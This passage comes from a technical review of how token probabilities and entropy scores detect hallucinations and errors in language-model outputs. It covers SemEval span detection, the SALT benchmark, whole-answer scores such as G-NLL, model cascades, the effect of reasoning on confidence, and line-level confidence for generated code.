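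Hong, Markchom and colleagues (2025), in *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, compare the text with external knowledge. They report an average IoU of 0.531 and an average correlation of 0.567 between their scores and the annotators' marks. Hikal, Nasreldin and Hamdi (2025), in *MSA at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, had one language model mark the spans and three others vote on them, and came first in Arabic and Basque. These systems depend on extra model runs or outside information, so their ranks give little evidence of how much token probabilities could have contributed.

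*HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Bala, Abubakar and colleagues, 2025) reports a moderate positive correlation, for English, between its detector's confidence scores and actual hallucinations. It also describes the exact boundaries of a hallucination as very hard to determine. In *CCNU at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), the Central China Normal University team had several language models annotate in parallel, imitating a crowd of human annotators. The team names disagreement between annotators as a problem for future work.

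Results from a single dataset may reflect that dataset's own rules for marking spans. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) compares uncertainty scores, language models and trained detectors on PsiloQA, a multilingual question-answering dataset. It then tests whether detectors trained on PsiloQA or RAGTruth also work on other benchmarks, including Mu-SHROOM, HalluEntity and 900 question-answering samples from RAGTruth. This second test is a useful check because a detector that has mainly learned one annotator's habits should do worse on another's labels.

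### Disagreement in machine translation

Word-level error detection in machine translation has the same labeling problem. A translator can often correct a sentence in several ways, each changing different words. If a translation has the wrong verb for its object, one annotator may mark the verb and another the object. A score that flags the verb is then correct under only one annotator's labels.

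In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested 14 metrics on 12 translation directions, using several sets of human labels. Some of the metrics come from a model's uncertainty and others from its internal workings. They conclude that unsupervised metrics have untapped potential, that supervised metrics have trouble when the labels are uncertain, and that evaluations with a single annotator are unreliable.

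Their last conclusion applies to the factual datasets too. In the SpanUQ study, only one person judged each span, so it can't show how often two people would have disagreed. Facts are less open to interpretation than translations, but annotators still have to decide which words an error belongs to.

### Errors from extracting claims and matching them to tokens

An error that the annotator does not extract is left out of the evaluation, so it doesn't lower a detector's AUROC, even though a reader would still encounter it. Obeso and colleagues measured how often this happens by rewording Wikipedia passages and inserting 904 known errors. Claude extracted 729 of them (80.6%) and labelled all of those correctly. It did not extract the text containing the other 175. It also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities it extracted.

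Claude sometimes made the opposite mistake and labelled phrases that did not appear in the answer. Obeso and colleagues removed these by requiring an exact match with the original text, but a phrase that matches can still have the wrong label.

In HalluEntity, the entity boundaries were harder to reproduce than the labels. Yeh and colleagues ran GPT-4o three times on some of the biographies, and the three sets of entities had an average overlap of 0.813, where 1 means identical sets. When the entities were the same, the runs agreed almost perfectly on whether they were true, with a kappa of 0.984, which corrects for chance agreement.

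HalluEntity also needs rules for deciding which words in a false claim to label as false. If a biography gives the right birth date but the wrong birthplace, only the place is labeled false, not "was born". If there is no similar fact to compare, the most informative words get the label. Suppose a biography says that Marta Velin "later moved to Graz", but she never moved. The rule would probably mark "Graz", although the model may have given "moved" a low probability and then "Graz" a high one. A token score that flags only "moved" would be marked down for a false alarm there and a miss at "Graz", even though it found the error.

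Many errors concern a relation between real things. In the LongFact++ answers, Claude's spans had a median length of five tokens, but some were much longer, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The academy and the year are real, but the claim can still be false about the person. No single token is wrong in that case, so the label has to cover the whole phrase. SpanUQ also had difficulty with relations. In one biography, it gave low uncertainty to the claim that an actor appeared in *The Manchurian Candidate*, but an uncertainty of 0.85 to a nearby claim about his role in the film, even though the samples consistently supported it.

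The choice of spans can also change the measured quality of a score. Zhang and colleagues divided the same answers in different ways and scored the pieces with the same simple probe. The AUROC was 0.861 for whole sentences and 0.777 for names and dates picked out by a standard tagger. However, fewer than half of the reference spans had a matching sentence, so the higher AUROC covers fewer of the claims. SpanUQ's detector matched 97% of the reference spans, but a match required an overlap of only 30% of the text the two spans covered together. A three-token span inside a ten-token claim would therefore count as a match, even though highlighting those three tokens might miss the error.

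## Tests on long outputs with exactly known answers

Many of these labelling problems disappear when each prompt has exactly one correct output that a program can compute. Amit and colleagues built a benchmark of such tasks, SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target), and ran more than 50 models on it, from half-billion-parameter models to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. A unit of the output counts as correct if it exactly matches the unit at the same position in the known answer, so no person or model has to judge it. Each answer also has only one acceptable wording, which removes one of the main reasons why correct text gets low token probabilities. Token scores should therefore be more likely to identify errors here than in ordinary prose.

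### Tasks, units and scores

The main results cover six tasks:

| Task | What the model has to write | Prompts | Single items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | The product of two matrices | 300 | 863 |
| Kronecker product | Each entry of one matrix times each entry of another | 300 | 8,618 |
| DNA translation | The complement of a sequence (A and T swap, C and G swap) | 300 | 28,972 |
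| Words collection | All words of one kind in a text, such as colours, in order | 300 | 6,000 |
| First-order logic | The truth values that follow from given formulas | 400 | 8,410 |
| Code | The output of a Python function for a given input | 148 | 1,934 |

The smallest units are single items, such as one matrix entry, and the larger ones are lines, such as one matrix row. Answers range from about three items for a matrix product to 97 for a DNA sequence. Long answers are hard even when the rule is trivial. On average, 37.8% of the items that models wrote in the DNA task were correct, compared with 68.0% in the code task.

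Suppose a model has to multiply the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The answer has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the model writes 52 instead of 50. Three of its four entries are correct, and one of its two rows. With one token per digit and invented probabilities, two of the scores are:

| Entry | Digit probabilities | Summed log-probability | Maximum probability |
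|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.98, 0.96 | −0.061 | 0.98 |
| 22 | 0.97, 0.90 | −0.136 | 0.97 |
| 43 | 0.95, 0.90 | −0.157 | 0.95 |
| 52 (wrong) | 0.99, 0.50 | −0.703 | 0.99 |

"Maximum probability" is the probability of the unit's most certain token. The maximum ranks the wrong entry first because the model was almost certain of its first digit, whereas the sum ranks it last. The other token scores are perplexity and its logarithm, the mean and median token probability, and the mean and maximum entropy. Amit and colleagues also tested P(True) and the model's stated confidence. They did not test the minimum token probability, which did well in several of the tests on speech and code.

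### Ranking lines and single items

When Amit and colleagues pooled units from all outputs, the scores ranked lines much better than they ranked single items (p = 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ across models). Within single outputs, the AUROC for single items was between 0.45 and 0.7 for many models. Giving every item in an output the same score would produce an AUROC of 0.5, so scoring items separately gained little or nothing for some of these models. The difference between lines and items was small for DNA and much larger for the word lists.

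Smaller spans are needed to locate an error precisely, but they do not make the score more reliable. A reader who relies on row scores still has to check every entry in the row, but may check the wrong entry when relying on entry scores. The line result also comes from the pooled comparison, so part of the advantage may reflect differences between easy and hard outputs. Zhou and colleagues found that ranking was better across questions than within them in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and measure.

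Lines can be easier to rank than single items when errors cluster, because weak signals add up. Suppose single items have an AUROC of 0.60 and their scores are independent and normally distributed. The average score of a five-item line then has an AUROC of 0.71 if all five items in a wrong line are wrong, but about 0.55 if only one is. Errors in SALT do cluster. After a prefix in which 15% of the items were wrong, only about half of the next items were correct.

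Some of this clustering comes from the rule that units must match by position. The complement of GATTACA is CTAATGT. If a model leaves out one A and writes CTATGT, the first three letters match, but the last three count as wrong because each is one place too early. The model may reasonably give those letters high probabilities, since they continue the sequence correctly. Amit and colleagues also tried an alignment algorithm that allows gaps, and accuracy rose on every task, most noticeably in logic. They kept the strict rule for their main results because a correct value in the wrong place in a matrix is still an error. That is sensible for matrices, but in lists and sequences the rule probably makes token scores look worse than they are at finding the original mistake. They tested the alignment algorithm's effect only on accuracy, so the size of the effect on ranking is unknown.

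### The best scores for ranking and calibration

Amit and colleagues compared scores using more than 500 pairs of results that differed only in the score. Summed log-probability ranked units best, both for single items and for lines. It is the logarithm of the span product, so length could account for part of its success, as it did for words in speech recognition. A five-digit product is probably harder to compute than a two-digit one, and a line with more items has more chances to contain an error. Comparing the sum with the number of tokens alone would show how much the probabilities add, but the paper does not include this comparison. The sum, mean and maximum rank one-token units identically, so the sum's advantage must come from tasks with longer units.

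For calibration, the main text ranks maximum probability first, though barely, while the appendix repeatedly names perplexity as the best choice. Either way, the result depends heavily on how the researchers converted scores into probabilities. They got the lowest ECE by sorting scores into bins and replacing each score with the fraction of training units in its bin that were correct. This made the ranking worse because every unit in a bin received the same score. A score that ignores a weak digit, as the maximum does, can still be well calibrated after this step.

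Low ECE does not imply a useful signal, even in real results. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) reports two sets of results in which the scores with no meaningful relation to correctness have the lower ECE.

Token scores did better than stated confidence and P(True) on both ranking and calibration. It is less clear whether the order among the token scores applies outside SALT. For lines, the order on SALT agreed fairly well with the order on AIME, a mathematics competition (rank correlations of 0.68 for AUROC and 0.74 for ECE), but only weakly with the order on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. SALT's errors are mostly mistakes in calculating, copying or keeping count, and the score that best detects those may not be the best at detecting a false date in a biography.

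### Editing the text before a unit

The errors could be clustered because one error causes the next, or only because some outputs are harder throughout. Amit and colleagues distinguished between these explanations in an experiment on the DNA task. Each correct letter in that task depends only on the input, so changing earlier letters in the output does not change which later letters are correct.

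1. Take a model's output and choose a target position.
2. Keep the prompt, but edit the output before the target. Replace some correct letters with random wrong ones, or some wrong letters with the correct ones.
3. Have the model write the target letter again.
4. Compare the result with what the same model writes at the same position after the unedited text.

The experiment produced 51,260 observations, including 4,910 with the original text. Corrupting the prefix lowered the chance of a correct target by 0.21 on average, and correcting it raised the chance by 0.08, after adjustment for the last ten letters. So errors cause further errors, as the work on snowballing suggested. But the random replacements may not have the same effect as natural mistakes, which are often skipped or repeated letters.

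The share of correct letters in the whole prefix had about twice the effect of the share in the last ten, with slopes of 0.37 and 0.19. These slopes measure the effect of a change in share, not of a single letter. In a prefix of 100 correct letters, corrupting the last ten lowers the share in the last ten from 1 to 0 and the overall share from 1 to 0.9. Taken at face value, the slopes imply that this lowers the chance of a correct target by about 0.23, while corrupting ten earlier letters lowers it by only about 0.04. A recent error therefore seems to do more damage than a distant one, but a long prefix has many more distant letters.

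Accuracy also fell as outputs got longer when the share of correct letters stayed the same. About 95% of that drop occurred within the first 67 letters. Amit and colleagues did not vary length experimentally, so this is weaker evidence than the edits.

All these results measure whether the next letter is correct, not the probability the model assigns to it, so they do not show that confidence stays high after an error. There is a hint that it does in a separate analysis of unedited outputs, where the ECE of the plain mean token probability rose from about 0.2 near the start to more than 0.5 near the end. Accuracy fell over the same stretch, so the most likely explanation is that the probabilities did not fall with it.

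### Confidence after written reasoning

Amit and colleagues also compared instruction-tuned models with reasoning-trained versions of the same size and design, and asked the instruction-tuned models to reason step by step. Overall, reasoning improved accuracy by 78.2% and calibration by 60.8%, but AUROC fell by 23.3%. These are relative changes, so an AUROC of 0.75 would fall to 0.58. The median falls reported in the appendix are much smaller, at about 5% for reasoning models, 2% for step-by-step prompts and 11.6% for both together. The 23.3% figure may be an average dominated by a few large drops, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

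The better calibration seems to come entirely from the higher accuracy, because reasoning had no significant effect on ECE once the researchers accounted for accuracy. Higher accuracy could also explain part of the worse ranking. If reasoning mainly corrects low-confidence errors, the remaining errors are mostly high-confidence ones, which are harder to find.

Other studies have found worse ranking with simpler answers. In Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on a set of science questions from 90.5% to 97.7%. The entropy over the answer options fell by almost three quarters, and AUROC fell from 0.860 to 0.774. AUROC fell on all three datasets with each of three reasoning prompts, both for this model and for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1.

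A change in accuracy cannot explain all of the extra confidence. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave seven models more than 15,000 questions and found that the models assigned their chosen option a higher probability when they reasoned before answering. The increase was larger when the option was wrong. ECE rose for five models and fell slightly for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. On the questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, accuracy was identical, but ECE rose for all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. SALT's improvement in calibration does not contradict this, because it came with a large gain in accuracy and SALT's researchers had refitted the scores.

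Welch and colleagues showed that the effect can set in after a single answer. They asked a model to reason through and answer 200 visual mathematics problems several times in a row, with all its earlier reasoning and answers still in the prefix. The answer's log-probability was clearly below zero in the first round but close to zero from the second round on, so the model appeared almost certain. They add that this also happens when the reasoning leads to the same conclusion without containing the exact answer.

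The size of the effect depends on the model. Müller and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one answer option. The reasoning models gpt-oss and Magistral did the same, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 spread the probability more widely and were better calibrated. The differences were more closely related to the developer than to the model's size, which suggests that training details matter.

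Qwen3 allows a cleaner test because the same model can run with reasoning on or off. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, combined six confidence signals in a linear model to predict correct answers. For Qwen3-8B, the coefficient on the answer's log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. Althoubi concludes that higher confidence in the answer predicts an error when reasoning is on. But the other five signals overlap with log-probability, so a negative coefficient does not prove that log-probability alone would rank wrong answers above right ones. For Qwen3-32B, the coefficient was negative in both modes.

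Reasoning affects other kinds of confidence differently. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question and used the share of the most common answer as the confidence. On school mathematics, models without instruction tuning were underconfident when they reasoned first. Their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that reasoning models are consistently better calibrated when they state their confidence in words. Neither result is about the probability of the answer tokens after a single chain of reasoning.

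SALT scores only the final answer, so it cannot show whether the reasoning contains the missing signal. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, suggests that it can. Answer entropy detected wrong "yes" answers with an AUROC of 0.432, compared with 0.786 for entropy over the reasoning. The 0.432 is partly an effect of pooling two benchmarks, since answer entropy scored 0.492 and 0.662 on them separately.

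The length of the reasoning did almost as well (AUROC 0.776), so entropy may have added little beyond length. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) likewise attributes much of what token confidence detects in its reasoning chains to their length. Word counts can also reflect length. Althoubi found that counting expressions such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's mathematics solutions gave an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after he removed the effect of length.

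## Tests on accepting, rejecting or choosing whole answers

Many systems don't have to locate errors within an answer. A program may only have to show or withhold an answer, pass a question to a larger model, or pick one of several answers. One score per answer is enough for these decisions, and whole-sequence likelihood works better for them than its failure to locate errors might suggest.

### The probability of the most likely sequence

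*Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter, 2024) derives a whole-answer score from scoring rules, which penalise a predicted distribution according to the outcome. The average penalty over a model's own outputs measures the model's uncertainty. Most earlier work uses the penalty $-\ln p(y \mid x)$, whose average is the entropy over all possible outputs. Researchers estimate this entropy from several sampled answers.

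Aichberger and colleagues use a simpler penalty, which is 0 if the output is the model's most likely sequence $y^*$ and 1 if it is anything else. The average penalty is then

$$1 - p(y^* \mid x)$$

This suits a decision in which an answer is either right or wrong, and it depends on a single sequence. Finding $y^*$ exactly would mean searching through all sequences, so the researchers approximate it with greedy decoding and add up the negative log-probabilities:

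$$\text{G-NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \max_{v}\, p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Greedy decoding can miss the most likely sequence because it chooses the most likely token at each step. For example, it would choose a first token with a probability of 0.6 over one with a probability of 0.4. If the best continuations have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 respectively, the first sequence has a probability of 0.30 and the second 0.36. In simulations with 20 possible tokens and four-token sequences, however, greedy decoding usually gave an accurate estimate, while entropy estimates varied widely between sets of samples.

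The full derivation has a second term for the possibility that the model's parameters are wrong. Aichberger and colleagues leave out this term, which is hard to estimate for a large model. The remaining term depends on how much probability the model assigns to one particular output. A wrong output can still have high probability, so how well G-NLL detects errors has to be tested.

The tests covered trivia, search queries and elementary mathematics, with Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Falcon Mamba 7B, each with and without instruction tuning. G-NLL, which needs no extra answers, had an average AUROC of 0.721. The best of five methods that compare ten sampled answers, a version of semantic entropy that only counts samples, had 0.707. When the researchers set aside the least certain fifth of the answers, accuracy on the rest was slightly higher with G-NLL (72.9%) than with the best sampling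 method (72.0%).

Dividing G-NLL by answer length made it worse in all 18 combinations of model, answer style and grading method. The average AUROC fell from 0.617 to 0.547 for full-sentence answers, but only from 0.720 to 0.713 for short phrases graded by the same judge model. Aichberger and colleagues attribute this to dilution. Even without the division, G-NLL was much weaker on sentences than on phrases.

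The argument also fits less well when many different outputs would be acceptable, because every wording except the most likely one counts as a miss. *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation* (Flores, Ernst and Cheung, 2025) addresses this with a score that rescales the probabilities of the 100 best beam search candidates to sum to 1, then adds up their squares. The score is 1 if one candidate has all the probability, 0.25 if four share it equally, and 0.01 if all 100 do. A model that divides its probability among a few good translations therefore still gets a fairly high score.

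The tests used two small models, BART and Flan-T5. For BART on German–English translation, the new score had a rank correlation of 0.65 with translation quality, compared with 0.03 for the average token probability of the best candidate. For Flan-T5 on the same task, the average did better (0.37 against 0.19). Neither score had a correlation above 0.16 on news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail. The comparison did not include the undivided sum, so it doesn't show whether the new score would beat G-NLL.

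### Translations detached from their source

Sequence probability had already done well at rejecting very bad translations. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, trained a German-to-English model and had professional translators label 3,415 of its translations, most of them chosen because a detector had flagged them. The translators labeled 294 as hallucinations. The best detector that did not need a human translation was the average log-probability per token, which ranks outputs as perplexity does. It performed about as well as COMET, a quality measure that does need one.

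Guerreiro and colleagues define hallucinations as translations that are detached from the source or repetitive. They do not count mistranslated names or dates. In one hallucination, a German sentence about moving into a room and opening the windows became "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Average token probability suits this definition because most or all of the output is wrong, leaving few confident, correct tokens to raise the average and hide the problem.

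The researchers also tried to replace bad translations. They took 200 with low average log-probability, generated ten alternatives to each by randomly switching off parts of the network, and chose one using COMET-QE, a version of COMET that needs no human translation. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%. COMET-QE was one of the worst hallucination detectors in the study, but choosing replacements with it worked better than choosing them with log-probability. So a score that is good for rejecting answers may not be the best for choosing between them.

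### Length bias in scores and in grading

A sum of log-probabilities tends to reject long answers, and an average can do the same to short ones. Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, found both effects in French-to-English translation. Some preference for short outputs was justified, because the longest translations often repeated phrases, but the sum penalised length too heavily. The model also became more confident later in its output, which helps explain why an average favours longer translations.

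One correction is to remove the trend directly. Vashurin and colleagues, whose length measurements appeared earlier, fit a regression that predicts uncertainty from the number of tokens $T$, and use the difference between the actual and predicted values:

$$u_{\text{corrected}} = u - (a + bT)$$

An answer then looks doubtful only if its uncertainty is high for its length. This helps when length is unrelated to quality, but if long answers are worse, as with the repetitive translations, the correction also removes useful information.

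Answer length can also distort the grading. A common rule counts an answer as correct if its F1 word overlap with a reference exceeds 0.5. If the reference is "1934" and the model writes "She was born in 1934", recall is 1 but precision is only 0.2, so F1 is 0.33 and the rule marks a correct answer wrong. The sum of log-probabilities also tends to be lower for the sentence than for the year alone, so a test that uses this sum as a confidence score counts the low value as a detected error, even though the answer is correct.

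A made-up test shows how large the effect can be. In it, 70% of short answers and 70% of long answers are correct, but the grader wrongly rejects 30% of the correct long ones. A score that measures only length has a true AUROC of 0.5 but a measured AUROC of 0.61. Collecting more answers would not remove this error.

Ielanskyi and colleagues compared 14 uncertainty scores and included answer length as a baseline. With grades averaged over several judge models, length alone finished in the top three in 31.2% of the question-answering tests, compared with 37.5% for G-NLL. When they used the grading method most favorable to each score, these figures rose to 56.2% for length and 68.8% for G-NLL. Part of G-NLL's success may therefore come from length. Aichberger and colleagues did not report length as a baseline.

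Their results also depend on the grader. On the same short phrases, the average AUROC of G-NLL was 0.826 when word overlap decided correctness and 0.720 when a judge model did. Aichberger and colleagues avoided the worst problem by not using word overlap to grade full sentences. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend averaging the results from several judges. They found that the standard deviation of the random variation from using a single judge could reach 0.04, more than many of the gaps between methods, and that using four judges halved this variation. They also recommend tasks with exact grading, such as code and mathematics.

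### Quantiles in model cascades

In a cascade, a small model answers first and a larger one takes over if the small model's score is too low. Gupta and colleagues built one from two sizes of Flan-T5 and compared scores based on the small model's token log-probabilities, including their sum, mean and quantiles (the minimum among them). They also trained a small neural network to decide from all of these scores together when the larger model should take over.

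They measured the quality of the final answers at every possible rate of passing questions on, and averaged over those rates. The table shows the percentage change compared with passing questions on at random:

| Task | Sum | Mean | Minimum | 40% quantile | 80% quantile | Trained rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | −2.6 | −0.3 | −2.0 | +5.1 | +7.3 | +10.4 |
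| TriviaQA | −13.1 | +3.6 | −13.1 | +4.8 | +2.4 | +15.5 |
| TyDiQA (questions in Swahili) | +9.7 | −5.2 | +7.1 | −9.0 | −9.7 | +5.2 |
| French to English | +2.8 | −1.0 | +2.8 | −1.0 | +2.2 | +3.0 |
| German to French | 0.0 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +1.5 | +2.8 | +3.6 |

No single quantile works for every task. In French-to-English translation, the minimum picked out repetitions and unknown characters, while the 80% quantile picked out short outputs in which even the more confident tokens were uncertain. On the Swahili questions, the plain sum beat every alternative, including the trained rule. The trained rule was the most consistent, matching or beating all the fixed rules on 10 of 17 datasets, but it needs examples with known answers for each task.

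In a cascade, it also matters whether the larger model would do better, which the small model's confidence doesn't measure. Passing on a question that neither model can answer wastes computation. This may explain why the sum did worse than chance on TriviaQA, where average quality was between 0.07 and 0.10 and many of the most doubtful questions were probably too hard for both models. Adding information from an early layer of the larger model improved the trained rule on most datasets but required some extra computation.

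### Combining the average with the maximum

The Calibrated Entropy Score combines a whole-answer average with the single most uncertain position. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, first collect the token entropies of many correct answers. Let $F(h)$ be the share of those entropies that are no higher than $h$. For a new answer with mean entropy $\bar h$ and maximum entropy $h_{\max}$, the score is

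$$\mathrm{CES} = \sqrt{F(\bar h)\, F(h_{\max})}$$

High values indicate a likely error. If the mean is higher than 80% of the reference entropies and the maximum is higher than 99%, the score is 0.89. If the mean is the same but the maximum is higher than only 90%, the score is 0.85. A second version builds $F$ from all answers, right or wrong, so it needs no labels.

The maximum token entropy becomes less informative as answers get longer. Villani and colleagues assume that token entropies in correct answers are independent draws from one distribution. Under that assumption, the median of $F(h_{\max})$ for a correct answer of $T$ tokens is $0.5^{1/T}$, which is 0.93 for 10 tokens and 0.995 for 128. In a long answer, $F(h_{\max})$ is almost always close to 1, so the score depends mostly on the mean.

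They tested ten models on eight question-answering datasets, with 500 answers for each combination. The version without labels won 66.8% of its pairwise comparisons with 16 other methods, but the gains in AUROC over perplexity were small. In the detailed results, which cover two of the models, the average gain was about 0.005 for Llama 3 8B and 0.004 for GPT-4o-mini. The largest gain was 0.021, and perplexity had the higher AUROC in 6 of the 16 model-dataset pairs. They also built $F$ from the same answers they used to test the score.

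The "perplexity" baseline in this test is probably the exponential of the mean entropy, not ordinary perplexity. It has exactly the same AUROC as mean entropy in all 16 cases, which would be very unlikely if it used the probabilities of the written tokens while mean entropy used the whole distributions.

Training can produce a larger gain. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka et al., 2025) starts from the average token entropy, which it calls the entropy production rate and computes from the 15 most probable tokens at each position. The trained version splits the entropy into the contributions of the most probable token, the second most probable and so on. A logistic regression learns weights for each rank's average contribution and its highest contribution anywhere in the answer.

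On TriviaQA, the AUROC for four models ranged from 0.746 to 0.814 with the plain average and from 0.820 to 0.858 with the trained score. The average gain was 0.07 on TriviaQA and 0.04 on WebQuestions, a dataset not used for training. Moslonka and colleagues did not test the averages and the maxima separately, so the gain may come partly from weighting the ranks differently. They warn that uncertainty about phrasing can cause false alarms, especially near the beginning of an answer.

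The trained weights can also score single tokens, although every training label applies to a whole answer. Researchers from the same laboratory judged the token scores acceptable in 78.1% of 334 samples. This percentage does not measure how many errors the scores found.

### Weak windows and answer tokens in reasoning

A reasoning trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens, so an average over all of it can hide a long stretch of low confidence. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepConf, a method that looks for such stretches. It measures how concentrated the probability is at each token, averages this over a sliding window of about 2,000 tokens, and can use the lowest window average as the trace's score. Other versions use the lowest tenth of the windows or only the end of the trace.

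DeepConf generates many traces for one question, discards those with low confidence and takes a vote among the remaining answers, giving more weight to those from confident traces. On the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, the best version reached 99.9% accuracy with 512 traces from gpt-oss-120b, compared with 97.0% for ordinary majority voting. The competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is about one problem. The larger benefit is the reduction in tokens generated, which was up to 84.7% in a version that stops a trace as soon as confidence over a window of tokens falls below a threshold.

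Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting*, score only the final answer within each output. Their method starts an answer with each of the ten most probable first tokens and continues each one greedily. It then finds the answer tokens $A$ in each output and averages the gap between the two most probable tokens at those positions:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A}\big(p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\big)$$

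Choosing answers by this gap raised the accuracy of PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, on school mathematics from 34.8% with greedy decoding to 63.2%. This result can be reconciled with the finding that written reasoning makes answer probabilities worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, because here some of the ten outputs contain reasoning and others give an answer immediately. Reasoning raises the model's confidence in its answer, so outputs with a large gap tend to be the ones that contain reasoning, and these are more often correct. This higher confidence would be less useful for comparing outputs that all contain reasoning.

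### The first few tokens of an argument

Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, tested whether the opening of a response is enough to predict its quality. GPT-4o-mini wrote arguments about student essays, either as an Advocate pointing out strengths or as a Skeptic pointing out weaknesses. GPT-5-mini then graded each argument on following instructions, reasoning and use of evidence, and flagged severe failures such as invented evidence.

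The table shows the best of many statistics for each role and set of essays:

| Essays and role | Best predictor of overall grade | Rank correlation | AUROC for severe failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7, Advocate | Median log-probability, whole response | 0.379 | 0.849 |
| Set 7, Skeptic | Range over first three tokens | 0.208 | 0.638 |
| Set 8, Advocate | Range over first three tokens | 0.320 | 0.759 |
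| Set 8, Skeptic | Range over first three tokens | 0.196 | 0.630 |

In their abstract, Keramati and colleagues call early-token confidence consistently the strongest predictor, but in one of the four cases a median over the whole response predicted the overall grade better. The best predictors of severe failures all came from the first three to five tokens. The researchers selected each best predictor on the same data they used to report its performance, so the performance figures are all probably too high. The grades also varied little, with 93.1% of responses getting full marks for evidence.

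This is probably because log-probabilities varied widely between responses in the first few tokens and much less afterwards. The first three tokens may indicate what kind of response will follow, but they can't contain an error two paragraphs later.

### Which decisions need a location

A program that withholds an answer, calls a larger model or picks one of several candidates can act on a single score for each answer. Local statistics, such as the lowest token probability or the average over a low-confidence window, can improve that score, but the program does not need to identify which tokens produced it. To stop a trace early, the program needs a score that updates during generation. Chain-of-thought decoding has to locate the answer within the output, but it does not have to locate errors.

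Correcting a date, looking up a doubtful claim or rewriting one line of code requires knowing which part of the answer may be wrong. This matters more for long outputs, which are rarely right throughout. If an answer contains 40 independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all are correct is about 13%. A system that accepts only flawless answers would reject about 87% of them, even with a perfect whole-answer score, and would discard about 33 correct claims for every two wrong ones.

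## Uses in code, data extraction and text shown to readers

Code is useful for checking whether a score identifies the part that needs changing, because running a program's tests shows whether a repair works. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) used such repairs to label individual lines and tokens.

### Lines of code that need repair

The labels come from a four-step procedure:

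1. GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small open model, writes a function, and hidden tests check it.
2. If the function fails, two stronger models propose repairs. They see the failed tests and, where one exists, a correct solution.
3. Of the repairs that pass every test, the researchers keep the one that changes least. If there is none, they fall back on the correct solution or drop the problem.
4. A token counts as wrong if the repair changes it or inserts something just before it. A line counts as right only if all its tokens do.

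In one example, the repair changes a single ">=", but many repairs are much larger. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, model-written repairs of GPT-4o's code changed 46% of the tokens on average, so the labels there often cover half the program.

Gros and Devanbu compared four sources of confidence for a line of code. One is the lowest token probability in the line. Multi-sampling generates five more programs and measures how many of them keep each token of the original. In self-reflection, the model is given its code again and lists a confidence for every line. The fourth source is a probe on the hidden states of a Qwen model with 0.5 or 7 billion parameters. The Qwen model processes the finished code, even when GPT-4o generated it.

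The main metric is the Brier skill score. If $B$ is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and $p$ is the share of lines that are right, then

$$\mathrm{BSS} = 1 - \frac{B}{p(1-p)}$$

A perfect score gets 1, and giving every line the same confidence $p$ gets 0. The researchers also applied Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter logistic curve to labelled examples. Each cell gives the line-level result for GPT-4o's code, then for Qwen's.

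| Source of confidence | AUROC | BSS, raw | BSS, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 0.61 / 0.55 | −0.34 / −1.18 | 0.03 / 0.01 |
| Multi-sampling | 0.72 / 0.72 | −0.13 / 0.01 | 0.13 / 0.13 |
| Self-reflection | 0.75 / 0.71 | −0.18 / −0.72 | 0.17 / 0.10 |
| Probe, 0.5B | 0.76 / 0.82 | 0.17 / 0.30 | 0.19 / 0.31 |
| Probe, 7B | 0.78 / 0.83 | 0.16 / 0.29 | 0.22 / 0.33 |

Rescaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of the token probabilities to 0.01, but only because it moved nearly every line's confidence close to the average. The skill score shows that the rescaled confidences retained almost no information.

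The AUROCs pool lines from all the programs, and 822 of GPT-4o's 1,368 programs contained no wrong lines. A score can therefore have a higher AUROC if it separates faulty programs from correct ones. Separating types of problem can also raise the AUROC, since GPT-4o passed the tests on 85% of the short exercises in HumanEval+ but only 24% of the tasks in RepoCod, which come from popular GitHub projects.

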